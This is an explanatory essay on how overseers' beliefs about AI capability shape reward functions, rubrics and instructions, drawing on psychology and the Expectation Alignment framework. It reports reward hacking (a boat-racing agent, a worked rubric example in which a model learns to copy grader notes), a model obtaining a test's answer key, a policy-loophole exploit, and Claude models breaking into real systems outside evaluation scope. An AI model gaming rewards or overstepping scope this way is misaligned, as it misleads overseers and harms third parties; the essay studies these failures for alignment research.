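# How overseers' beliefs about what is feasible shape AI objectives, rubrics and rewards

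## Specifications, options and beliefs about capability

Before anyone can train, grade or instruct an AI system, somebody has to write down what counts as good behaviour. This written standard, the specification, may be a formula that assigns points, a checklist for a grader or a paragraph of instructions. The overseer, the person who writes or applies it, decides what to mention based partly on what they believe the system can do. If those beliefs are wrong, the specification can be wrong too. For example, it may omit something the overseer believes is impossible, however welcome or harmful that would be. The specification therefore reflects the overseer's beliefs about the system's ability as well as their wishes.

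A series of security tests at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how this can happen. In each test, the model had to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, and put no limits on where it could look. Anthropic believed this was true, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that clear wording about which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept the model off the internet. The post does not explain why that wording was missing, but a rule about internet use would seem unnecessary to someone who thought the machine had no access. The missing rule was not the only cause.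 In September 2026, Anthropic revised its account to report a fourth incident and its finding that some of the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

### From a written standard to behaviour

The simplest specification is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a reward function shapes behaviour using the example of a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off. The thermostat gets 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the switch at random. Training then repeatedly makes the actions that earned points a little more likely, until the thermostat settles on a policy, or rule for choosing actions, something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

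The one-line reward function here is complete because a thermostat can take only two actions. If the thermostat also had an arm and a box of matches, that line would no longer be enough, because it could also keep the reading at 70 by lighting a small fire under the sensor.

A language model has far more than two options. Its action is a whole piece of text, or a long series of steps with tools. For open-ended work overseers often score it with a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights. Lambert prints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. It has ten criteria, among them that there are exactly five artifacts, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the language is engaging. A second model, the verifier, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking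 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the arithmetic that turns those marks into a reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a positive weight describes something the overseer wants, and the answer earns that weight by satisfying the criterion. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and the answer earns the weight's absolute value by avoiding the fault. The result lies between 0 and 1.

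The formula for $R$ includes only behaviour that some criterion describes, so a brilliant addition and a dangerous one can both leave $R$ unchanged. Writing negative criteria doesn't help much with faults that nobody expects. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a typical example, describes "pitfall" criteria in its guidance as covering common mistakes or omissions, so somebody must already have seen them.

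Developers can give a model instructions without scoring its responses at the time. For example, a system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, and earlier training has made the model likely to follow it. Lambert gives the example of instructing a chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate.

Reward functions, rubrics and instructions all stand in for the true objective, which is what the overseer would want if they knew every option the system had. The proxy reward is the score that training increases in its place. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the proxy in a way the overseer does not want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts a well-known case in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave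 points and never finished the race, an option OpenAI had not anticipated.

### Two sets of options

The boat had an option its designers did not know about. The believed option set contains the behaviours the overseer thinks the system could produce, and the actual option set contains those it can produce, now or later in training. Training and better tools keep adding to the actual set. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work arguing that rubrics fixed before training can miss behaviours that emerge only as the policy changes. An overseer can also ask for something the system cannot do, but that error tends to become obvious when the system fails.

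When an AI has more options than its overseers believe, their specification can fail to request a good option or forbid a bad one. The open internet connection at Anthropic was a bad option that nobody forbade.

The nearest documented case of a good option that nobody asked for comes from τ2-bench, a customer-service test. The model plays an airline agent whose written policy bars changes to basic economy bookings, and the test counted refusing such requests as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed cabin upgrades, and allowed flight changes on upgraded bookings, so it upgraded the booking and then changed the flight. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the solution was legitimate, and the test scored it as a failure because it was "unanticipated".

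The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the same model, describes the manoeuvre less favourably, as a loophole that conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy. Anthropic reports that the behaviour stopped once the policy ruled out any path to a modification. It also built a corrected version of the airline test, on which the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, though the corrections covered other faults in the tasks and grading as well. Whether the test's designers had overlooked a good option or a bad one depends on what the airline would want, which the written policy does not settle. Neither document shows that the designers thought models incapable of the manoeuvre, and they may simply not have noticed that it was possible.

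### The literature review

Suppose an overseer wants an AI to write a literature review on a medical question. A competent summary of ten papers is worth 5 to the overseer. Reading all 400 relevant papers and reanalysing their data would be worth 10. Copying the grader's private notes would be worth −10, because it would produce a review no one can trust and hide that fact. The overseer thinks only the ten-paper summary is possible.

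Suppose the rubric has six criteria worth one mark each. Five cover the qualities of a decent summary, such as relevant papers, accurate findings and clear prose. The sixth requires the review to make every point in the grader's notes, which somebody compiled from a handful of papers. A good summary of ten papers and the 400-paper reanalysis both meet the first five criteria but miss something in the notes, so each scores 5, while the copied notes score 6.

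| Option | In the believed set? | Worth to the overseer | Rubric score | Worth minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise ten papers | Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Read 400 papers and reanalyse the data | No | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the grader's notes | No | −10 | 6 | −16 |

This rubric has no fault on the believed set, the options the overseer thinks are feasible. It scores the summary at exactly its worth, and it would take points off a sloppier summary, as the overseer would want. An overseer who tested the rubric on every option they could think of would find nothing to fix. According to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), designers do roughly this in practice. They think of some scenarios and make sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in those. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that any non-trivial proxy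 can be exploited, but the proof concerns policies in general. A proxy can still be perfect on a shortlist of options, and the overseer is considering only a shortlist.

The last column of the table shows the proxy gap, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines as the true objective minus the proxy reward. The gap is zero for the option the overseer had in mind, positive for a good option that the rubric scores too low, and negative for a bad option that it scores too high. Wang and colleagues stress that a proxy gives the same score to very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. The summary and the reanalysis, which both score 5, are another example.

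How these scores affect training depends on which options the system tries. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that scores several attempts at the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. If the attempts are all summaries and reanalyses, every score is 5 and every difference is zero, so training does not favor the reanalyses, which are better. If one attempt in four copies the notes instead, the average rises to 5.25. The copy scores 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while the other three attempts, including the reanalysis, score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If this continues, the score climbs from 5 to 6 while the review's worth falls from 5 to −10, and anyone who watches only the score sees an improvement.

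Copying the notes is a realistic option. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 obtained the answer key to a web-browsing test while taking it.

The two omissions also need separate repairs. Deducting 16 points for copying changes the scores to 5 for summarising, 5 for the reanalysis and −10 for copying. This stops the cheating but still gives the reanalysis no extra reward. Adding 5 points for the reanalysis instead makes the scores 5, 10 and 6. The best option now scores highest, but a system that cannot yet do the reanalysis will still learn to copy, because copying scores higher than summarising.

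The grader in this example makes no mistakes, so the problem lies entirely in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish such limitations in the rubric from verifier errors, in which the verifier credits criteria that the answer has not met. In real training, they found that even with a strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who worked without it preferred the model as it was before training. Their experiment shows the harm caused by gaps in a rubric, but not why the rubric's writers left them.

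### Feasibility filtering and its look-alikes

Feasibility filtering means leaving an option out of a specification because the overseer believes the system cannot carry it out. The phrase is not an established term. Perhaps the closest formal statement of the idea is in *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), which remarks that people may ignore states they wrongly think impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

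Feasibility filtering is often sensible, because criteria take effort to write and an overseer who is right about the system's limits loses nothing by leaving out what lies beyond them. No specification can cover everything anyway. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes this point about language models, whose possible outputs are too many to list. But feasibility filtering removes options at and beyond the edge of what the overseer thinks the system can do, which are the ones a more capable system is likely to gain next. Omissions for lack of time or space have no particular reason to fall there.

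Other causes can produce the same omission in a rubric. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why rewards are incomplete, drawn from the economics of contracts, and several are easy to confuse with filtering.

The overseer of the literature review may have forgotten about reanalysis. A reminder would then be enough to make them consider it again, even if they learned nothing new about the AI. In practice, forgetting an option and filtering it out as infeasible are hard to separate, because someone who has long assumed that machines cannot reanalyse data may stop thinking of reanalysis as something to ask for.

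Or the overseer may want the reanalysis and know that the system can do it, but be unable to tell a sound one from a plausible fake. Economists call the equivalent problem in contracts non-contractibility, where the parties leave out a term because no court could verify whether it was met. This overseer needs a better way to check the work, and evidence that the system is more capable would not help.

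The overseer may not want the reanalysis. Someone who needs two pages for a Friday meeting may value it no more than the summary, in which case the rubric is accurate and there is no gap to explain. An outsider can easily miss this and mistake a modest request for a failure of imagination.

Finally, an overseer may know about the option and see its value but decide not to ask for it. The computing bill may be too high, or the data may include patients' records. The overseer may also plan to start with a simple rubric and revise it after the first results, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare to contracts that the parties expect to renegotiate. In all of these cases, the option is in the believed set and the overseer has considered it.

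One way to tell these cases apart is to ask the overseer first whether they would want the data reanalysed if that were possible, and then whether they think it is possible. An overseer who filtered out the option as impossible will answer yes and then no, and should change the rubric after a demonstration. The order matters because telling the overseer at the start that the system can reanalyse the data would also remind them of the option, so forgetting could look like filtering. The finished rubric doesn't show the answers to these questions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* includes alternatives that people rejected but did not record in its list of what a prompt fails to convey, and options dismissed as impossible are among these alternatives.

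## Why people leave out options they think impossible

Overseers may leave an option out of a specification because it never occurs to them, because they think of it and dismiss it as impossible, or because they have believed it impossible for so long that they no longer want it. Psychologists have studied in some detail which options come to mind, though mostly in people thinking about other people's options rather than a machine's.

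### What comes to mind

Nobody can consider every conceivable option before choosing one. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) surveyed work across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They think this habit probably exists because it helps people make decisions.

*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports an experiment on what people treat as possible before they have had time to think. Participants read short stories about someone with a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible. In one story, which Phillips (2017) recounts on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The proposed solutions are hailing a taxi (ordinary), banging on the car until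 it starts (improbable), teleporting (physically impossible), sneaking onto public transport (immoral) and selling the car for a ride (irrational). The stories contained 144 such events. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half could reflect first.

People in a hurry called the immoral and irrational solutions impossible almost 40% of the time, while people who reflected rarely did, according to Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral actions alone, a quarter when people reflected and as many as half when they hurried. Phillips's figure also covers irrational actions, which may account for some of the difference. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews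 before the researchers collect data.

Phillips and Cushman found that other judgements, such as whether somebody was forced to act, matched the answers about possibility that people gave within 1.5 seconds, not the ones they gave after reflection. This default sense of what is possible may therefore also influence overseers, who have much longer to write a rubric.

This default mostly screens out wrong or foolish behaviour. In a later repeat of the test, hurried participants were more willing than reflective ones to call physically impossible events possible. The result therefore better fits an overseer who fails to consider that a model might cheat than one who fails to consider that it might give an unusually good answer.

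Participants in those studies judged options that somebody else had written. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind*, asked people to produce the options themselves. In their first experiment, 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount of everyday things, and another 100 gave the first number that came to mind. For hours of television in a day, the estimated average was 3.38, the ideal was 1.63 and the first number was 2.87. The first number fell between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 things, about twice as often as chance would predict.

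Their second experiment used an invented hobby called flubbing. Each of 400 participants saw how many minutes 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants read that flubbing was good for you, and others read that more than a few minutes was dangerous. The first number of minutes that came to mind averaged 60.47 in the healthy condition and 33.78 in the dangerous one. The participants' estimates of the average they had seen were much closer together, at 49.48 and 40.77.

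Bear and colleagues then compared formulas for the chance that an amount $x$ comes to mind. The best one multiplied how common the amount was by how good it was:

$$\text{Mult}(x) = \text{Stat}(x)\times\text{Ideal}(x) + C$$

$\text{Stat}(x)$ is how often the amount occurred, $\text{Ideal}(x)$ is how good it was on a scale with a maximum of 1, and $C$ is a small constant that gives every amount some chance. This formula fitted the answers better than one that added frequency and goodness, even though the additive one had two extra adjustable weights.

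Whether people multiply probability by goodness or add the two matters a good deal when an option seems very unlikely. Suppose the overseer of the literature review in the previous section expects 90 reviews in 100 to be ten-paper summaries and only 1 in 100 to be a reanalysis of 400 papers, and that the summary has a goodness of 0.5 and the reanalysis 1. Leaving out the constant, multiplication gives 0.45 and 0.01, so the summary is 45 times as likely to come to mind. Addition with equal weights gives 1.4 and 1.01, so the summary is only about 1.4 times as likely. If people multiply, an overseer who thinks the reanalysis is nearly impossible will seldom think of it, however good it would be.

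That is an extrapolation, because Bear and colleagues varied how often people did something, not whether they could do it. An overseer might think an option is possible but rare.

Which options people think of may also depend on past experience. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, argue from eight experiments that people first think of actions that have generally been valuable, and only then plan in detail with that short list. If overseers do the same, they may not think to ask a new model to do a task that every earlier model failed, even if the new model could do it easily.

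The wording of a question also seems to affect which options people think of. In *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"*, adults learned about a fictional tool that worked better the longer it was, or one that worked better the shorter it was. The first length they thought of tended towards the lengths that worked better, but their predictions of a randomly chosen tool's length did not. An overseer who tries to predict what a model will do may therefore think of different behaviours from one who asks what a good answer looks like.

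### From "possible" to "should"

Overseers mostly write about what a system should do, and people's hurried judgments of what someone should do resemble their judgments of what is possible. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Acierno, Mischel and Phillips asked 584 people about 240 actions in 12 stories. In one story, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class and realises that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She could serve ice cream instead, lie about the cake, or discover a nut-free cake in the house. Each participant answered one of five questions about every action, such as whether it was morally acceptable or whether Emily should do it.

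People who had to answer within 1.55 seconds were more likely than those who answered more slowly to judge improbable, irrational and impossible actions impermissible, even though some, such as discovering a spare cake, would harm nobody. A separate group judged whether the same actions were possible. Across the actions, hurried judgements of possibility correlated with both hurried moral judgements (0.68 to 0.80, depending on the question) and slower ones (0.53 to 0.71).

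These correlations cannot show that beliefs about possibility cause the moral judgements. Moral judgements could instead shape beliefs about possibility, as they seem to when people call stealing impossible. But if beliefs about possibility do affect what people think should happen, an overseer who quickly lists what a good answer should contain may leave out anything that seems impossible, without deciding to.

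*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, however, reports experiments in which people assigned moral requirements whether or not the person could meet them, whatever the type or duration of the inability, but blame depended heavily on ability. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Acierno and colleagues found that moral judgments were most closely linked to possibility when people answered in a hurry. Given time to think, people may be able to say that something ought to happen even though it cannot. This is mildly encouraging for overseers, because believing that a system will fail need not stop them from judging what it ought to do.

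### Options nobody wants

In the multiplicative formula, a worthless option has almost no chance of coming to mind, however likely it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, proposes something similar in *Missing the weird alternative*. He says people who suggest a single goal for an advanced AI, such as producing smiles, picture an AI that makes people happy. They miss that it could get more smiles by giving everyone regular doses of heroin, or by turning all matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces.

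Yudkowsky suggests that when people look for ways to reach a goal, they search only among outcomes they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar does not consider dynamite, because they would never want to use it. An overseer could leave the copied notes in the literature review out of a rubric for the same reason. This would not be feasibility filtering, since the overseer might readily agree that a model could copy the notes, but it would leave the same gap in the rubric.

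Yudkowsky also suggests that people may not consider options like microscopic smiley faces without deliberate effort, because in almost all human experience tiny molecular things do not solve most problems. Or someone may notice that happy people smile and stop before asking whether anything else would produce more smiles. This is speculation about psychology, and he presents most of it as assumed for the sake of argument.

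He also raises an objection to his own account. If people could search only among outcomes they like, chess players could never look for their opponent's best move, yet they do so constantly. He replies that seeing the board from the other side may take a deliberate step, which someone with warm feelings towards an AI might skip. People also find it easy to imagine an opponent who wants to beat them, but they have had no practice imagining one that wants only smiles.

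The objection refutes any claim that people cannot think of bad options. In *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024) gave participants puzzle pieces whose size hinted at their value. Participants concentrated on the promising pieces in some versions of the task, but looked at the poor ones first in versions where checking them was useful.

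Yudkowsky's reply has some indirect support, however. Phillips and Cushman suggest that people have a second way of thinking, which allows for immoral behaviour by others. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips says people use the first, which excludes immoral actions, for their own behaviour and for "people close to you". Overseers might therefore list different faults depending on whether they think of a model as a colleague or as an opponent, though neither team tested this.

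Yudkowsky says that someone who had merely failed to think of the heroin should change their mind as soon as another person mentions it. He reports, without giving data, that people resist much more than that, and he suspects they are defending the outcome they find pleasant. If he is right, reminding people of an unwanted option will not always lead them to include it in a specification.

### How much people leave out anyway

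People also omit things that are both feasible and important to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in a major decision. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about 30 and marked which of those matched something they had already written. Any ticked objective without a match was one the student had left out.

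| Study | Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives already listed | Relevant objectives recognised later | Missed at least one of their top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing a business school, in hindsight | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 71% |
| 2 | Choosing a business school, in hindsight | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 79% |
| 3 | Choosing a summer internship, still under way | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | Not ranked |

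In all three studies, the students had missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, including many important ones. In Study 1, 10% of participants had not listed their top objective. Participants in that study ranked their objectives immediately, so they might have favoured the ones they remembered writing. In Study 2, Bond and colleagues waited about a week before asking for the ranking, and 35% of participants had missed their top objective.

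The students in Study 3 were choosing an internship. They had a week to think, got a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people. They still missed about half of their objectives, and rated the missed ones 6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed. Bond and colleagues included an irrelevant objective, mentoring other employees, to check that students were paying attention, and students rated it only 2.9.

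The students do not seem to have been lazy with their own lists, or to have ticked extra items to look thorough. If laziness were the cause, students who wrote short lists should have recognised more items later, but they did not. Students padding their answers would have had little reason to rate the extra items so highly. If anything, the figures may be too low, because participants were generous in matching items to their own lists. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as having covered good networking contacts.

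The company case began in 1995, when Keeney helped the disk-drive maker Seagate set objectives for its new software business. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and then sent each of them a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. On average, each executive had named 14 of them (36%). The managers agreed as a group that the full list was what the company wanted. This group agreement is weaker evidence than the student studies provide, because it does not show that every executive would have ticked all 39.

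Bond and colleagues measured omission in general, not omission caused by a belief that something is infeasible. Their lists contained ordinary things such as good pay, interesting colleagues and a convenient location, which students had no reason to think an employer or school couldn't provide. If rubric writers are similar, a rubric could lack half of what its writer cares about even when the writer judges the system's abilities perfectly. A missing criterion alone is therefore weak evidence that the writer underestimated the system.

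Bond and colleagues also had no direct evidence that incomplete lists led to worse decisions. A student who forgets to write "good location" may still notice during a visit that a school is in a dull town. A grader who follows a rubric has less opportunity to correct for a missing item.

### Options considered and dismissed

Feasibility filtering is easiest to see when an overseer considers an option and dismisses it, which can be sensible. Suppose a criterion takes effort $c$ to write and test, would bring a benefit $v$ if the system turned out to be capable, and the overseer puts the chance of that at $p$. The criterion is worth writing only if $pv > c$. For the reanalysis, let $v$ be 5 and $c$ be 0.5. An overseer who puts the chance at 1% expects to gain 0.05 and leaves the criterion out. If the same overseer, with the same wishes, put the chance at 30%, the expected gain would be 1.5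 and they would write it.

Software developers have long had customers who do not ask for things they would value. Kansas State University's *Discovering Requirements*, a teaching text, divides what customers need into conscious, unconscious and undreamed requirements. Conscious requirements are those the customer can state, and unconscious ones are so familiar that the customer does not think to mention them. Undreamed requirements are those the customer has not imagined, usually because they don't know what software can do. For example, a company that runs on paper forms tends to ask for the same forms on a screen, and not for software that links the data between them, because paper forms could not do that.

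By this definition, an undreamed requirement has never occurred to the customer, so nobody has dismissed it. It is still closer to feasibility filtering than anything in the studies by Bond and colleagues, because the customer's understanding of the technology keeps it off the list. A customer who had once considered linked data and decided it was too hard would make the same request, and the developer could not tell which had happened.

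People can also leave out what they want when they turn it into a request for something they think is feasible. A requirements textbook in O'Reilly's online library describes clients who ask for a particular implementation, get it, and find that it does not solve their problem, which they had never stated. The overseer of the literature review may want to know whether a treatment works but, believing that a model can only summarise, ask for a summary of ten papers. The specification then contains the overseer's guess about what is feasible but not the question they wanted answered.

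Habit makes it harder for people to notice that they are leaving options out. *Revealing Invisible Requirements*, on the business analysis trade site Modern Analyst, warns that people often know the existing system so well that they assume things must stay as they have always been. *Unknown knowns*, the abstract for a panel at a requirements engineering conference, says one reason customers withhold what they know is that they do not realise its value. Both sources describe professional experience and do not count how often either thing happens.

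### Wishes that fade

The overseer in each of these cases would still be glad to have the missing option. In other cases, people stop wanting what they think they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster called a want that has adjusted to what seems possible an adaptive preference. People make this adjustment without noticing, typically by placing less value on whatever is out of reach. Elster contrasted it with the deliberate training of desires that the Stoics recommended.

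An overseer who has watched several generations of models invent statistics might come to feel that reanalysing data is not really what a literature review is for. The test from the previous section asks overseers whether they would want the data reanalysed if that were possible. This overseer would sincerely answer no, so the test could not distinguish them from someone who only ever wanted two pages for a Friday meeting.

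Not every such change is a distortion. Someone who will never be a concert pianist may be better off caring about something else, and an overseer who stops hoping for reanalysis can spend the time getting better summaries. Elster's account allows for coming to terms with limits, since his complaint is about a process that works without the person's awareness.

It is then unclear which preference is the overseer's real one. The true objective assumes full knowledge of the options, so it reflects the preference they would hold after learning that reanalysis is possible. That seems right if they stopped wanting the reanalysis only because it looked hopeless, since that reason no longer applies. It is less clear if they have since made other changes. An overseer who hired two statisticians to do the reanalysis may now gain little from a model that can do it, and their lack of interest should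 count as their real preference.

Elster proposed reversibility as one way to recognise an adaptive preference. If the wish returns once the option becomes available, the earlier indifference probably came from thinking it was unavailable. To apply this test, an overseer would watch the model do a reanalysis before saying whether they want one. The result would not be conclusive, because people who grade AI outputs often change their criteria after seeing some, and an impressive demonstration could create a new wish.

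### Separating disbelief from forgetting

None of the experiments described here varied what reward or rubric writers believed a system could do and then counted what they left out. Bear and colleagues varied how common and how good an amount seemed, but their participants were not writing instructions for a machine. Bond and colleagues counted omissions without varying any belief.

Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups of rubric writers the same list of possible outputs, including the reanalysis, and telling only one group that the model cannot produce it. Since both groups would have just read about the reanalysis, forgetting could not easily explain a difference between their rubrics. Researchers could then ask both groups how much they would value a reanalysis, to see whether the group told it was impossible had only left it out or had also begun to want it less.

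## Reward functions written for a machine the designer misjudges

Mechergui and Sreedharan's Expectation Alignment framework is the most direct formal treatment of overseers who misjudge what a system can do. It grew out of their earlier paper *Goal Alignment* (2023), in which a person chooses a goal based on what they believe a robot can do, and asks it only for tea.

### Two models of one robot

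The framework describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Each task has two versions, the robot's domain $\mathcal{D}^R$, which contains the actual actions and probabilities, and the human's domain $\mathcal{D}^H$, which contains what the overseer believes them to be.

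The overseer also has beliefs about how the robot plans. Mechergui and Sreedharan represent these as a function $\mathcal{P}^H$, which takes a domain and a reward and returns the policies the overseer thinks the robot might choose. They represent the overseer's wishes as a set of expectations, each constraining how often the robot visits certain states. "Keep off the table" requires a frequency of zero, and "reach the kitchen" requires one above zero.

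A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the overseer thinks the robot might choose meets every expectation in $\mathcal{D}^H$. It is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal for that reward in $\mathcal{D}^R$ violates an expectation there. An overseer can therefore check a reward without error and still misspecify it, because they check it in $\mathcal{D}^H$ and the robot acts in $\mathcal{D}^R$.

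Feasibility filtering fits these definitions. Suppose the overseer wants the robot to stay off the table but believes it cannot jump that high. In $\mathcal{D}^H$ every policy keeps the robot off the table, so a reward with no penalty for jumping is human-sufficient. If the robot can in fact jump onto the table, and the quickest route to the kitchen goes over it, the same reward is misspecified.

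The framework also covers mistakes about what an action does. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the task then ends. Suppose the right-hand switch is the safe one, but the overseer thinks it is the left-hand one. They give 1 point for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, so the robot ends up in the unsafe state. Swapping the points would fix this, but the overseer would accept only rewards that make the robot press left, because they believe pressing right is unsafe.

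This example proves the framework's first theorem, that for some pairs of domains and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. No single "true" reward works in both the believed domain and the real one, although the goal of ending up safe is the same in both. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that this rules out methods that infer one true reward from the written one.

However, the proof depends on the robot earning points only for the press itself, since it cannot act once it reaches an end state. If the overseer could give the point for being in the safe state, the robot would press right to get it. The overseer, who expects it to press left, would accept the same reward. Rewarding the outcome instead of the means removes this conflict, but it does not address an outcome the overseer never mentioned, such as a robot on the table.

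### Asking about the states nobody mentioned

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm uses the written reward to infer what the overseer might have expected. It assumes that the robot knows $\mathcal{D}^H$, that the overseer expects an optimal policy, and that every expectation either forbids a state or requires a visit to one. If the overseer was satisfied with the reward, no optimal policy in $\mathcal{D}^H$ visits a forbidden state, and every optimal policy visits all the required ones.

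1. In $\mathcal{D}^H$, list the states that no optimal policy visits. Every forbidden state is on this list.
2. List the states that all optimal policies visit. Every required state is on this one.
3. In $\mathcal{D}^R$, look for a policy that visits everything on the second list and nothing on the first.
4. If there is none, ask the user about a state that stands in the way: "do I need to avoid *s*?" or "do I need to visit *s*?" Update the lists and return to step 3.

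Linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints, do the work. To test whether state $s_i$ belongs on the first list, the algorithm solves

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) + \alpha\sum_a x(s_i,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) = V^*$$

where $x(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency with which the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the written reward, $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $V^*$ is the best achievable total. Further constraints keep the frequencies consistent with the probabilities in $\mathcal{D}^H$. The equality allows only optimal policies, and the second term favours those that visit $s_i$. If the frequency of visits is still zero, $s_i$ goes on the list.

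No policy in $\mathcal{D}^H$ reaches the table, so the table goes on the first list even though the overseer never thought of it as a hazard. The robot will keep off the table unless it cannot otherwise reach its goals, in which case it will ask. This is a good way to handle harmful options that an overseer thought impossible.

The algorithm handles good outcomes poorly. If the overseer of the literature review believes a reanalysis of 400 papers is impossible, the reanalysis goes on the same list as the table, and the algorithm avoids it. Even if the overseer is asked about the reanalysis, the question is only whether the system must avoid it, so answering "no" permits the reanalysis without requesting it.

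Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, at four sizes each, with five random layouts per size. In the walkway task, the closest of the five to feasibility filtering, the robot could use a moving walkway that the human did not know about. In the others, the human was wrong about obstacles, doors, terrain or paths. The table gives average results on the largest grid of each kind for the algorithm and for a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method for inferring the true objective from the written reward.

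| Task | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

These numbers of questions are small, given that the algorithm could in principle have queried the user about every state. Minimax-regret querying, another method that queries the user, solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes. Inverse reward design took less than a second but could not query the user, while the new algorithm cannot by construction choose a policy that violates an expectation. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of querying the user.

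A program answered each question from the correct list of forbidden and required states, and no people took part. A real overseer might be confused by a question about a table they think the robot can't reach. The robot also needs an accurate record of the overseer's mistaken beliefs before it starts, which would be hard to get in practice.

### Rewards that agree until the options change

The table is one case of a general problem. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes it:

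$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If the overseer believes that no policy can reach some state, then $F^{\pi}$ is zero there for every policy they compare. The reward for that state could be −100, 0 or 100 without changing any comparison, so the overseer can't find the right number by thinking harder about the policies they believe are possible.

The literature review shows this with two rewards. Reward A is the original rubric. Reward B is the same rubric, but it also gives 5 points for a sound reanalysis and deducts 16 for copying the notes. A careless summary is worth 3 to the overseer and meets three of the criteria.

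| Option | Believed possible? | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless ten-paper summary | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Careful ten-paper summary | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Reanalysis of 400 papers | No | 5 | 10 |
| Copy of the grader's notes | No | 6 | −10 |

Reward B matches the overseer's wishes exactly, but an overseer who considers only summaries cannot tell it from reward A, because B's two extra lines never apply to anything they imagine. Those lines take effort to write and check, so the overseer has a small reason to prefer the wrong reward, A.

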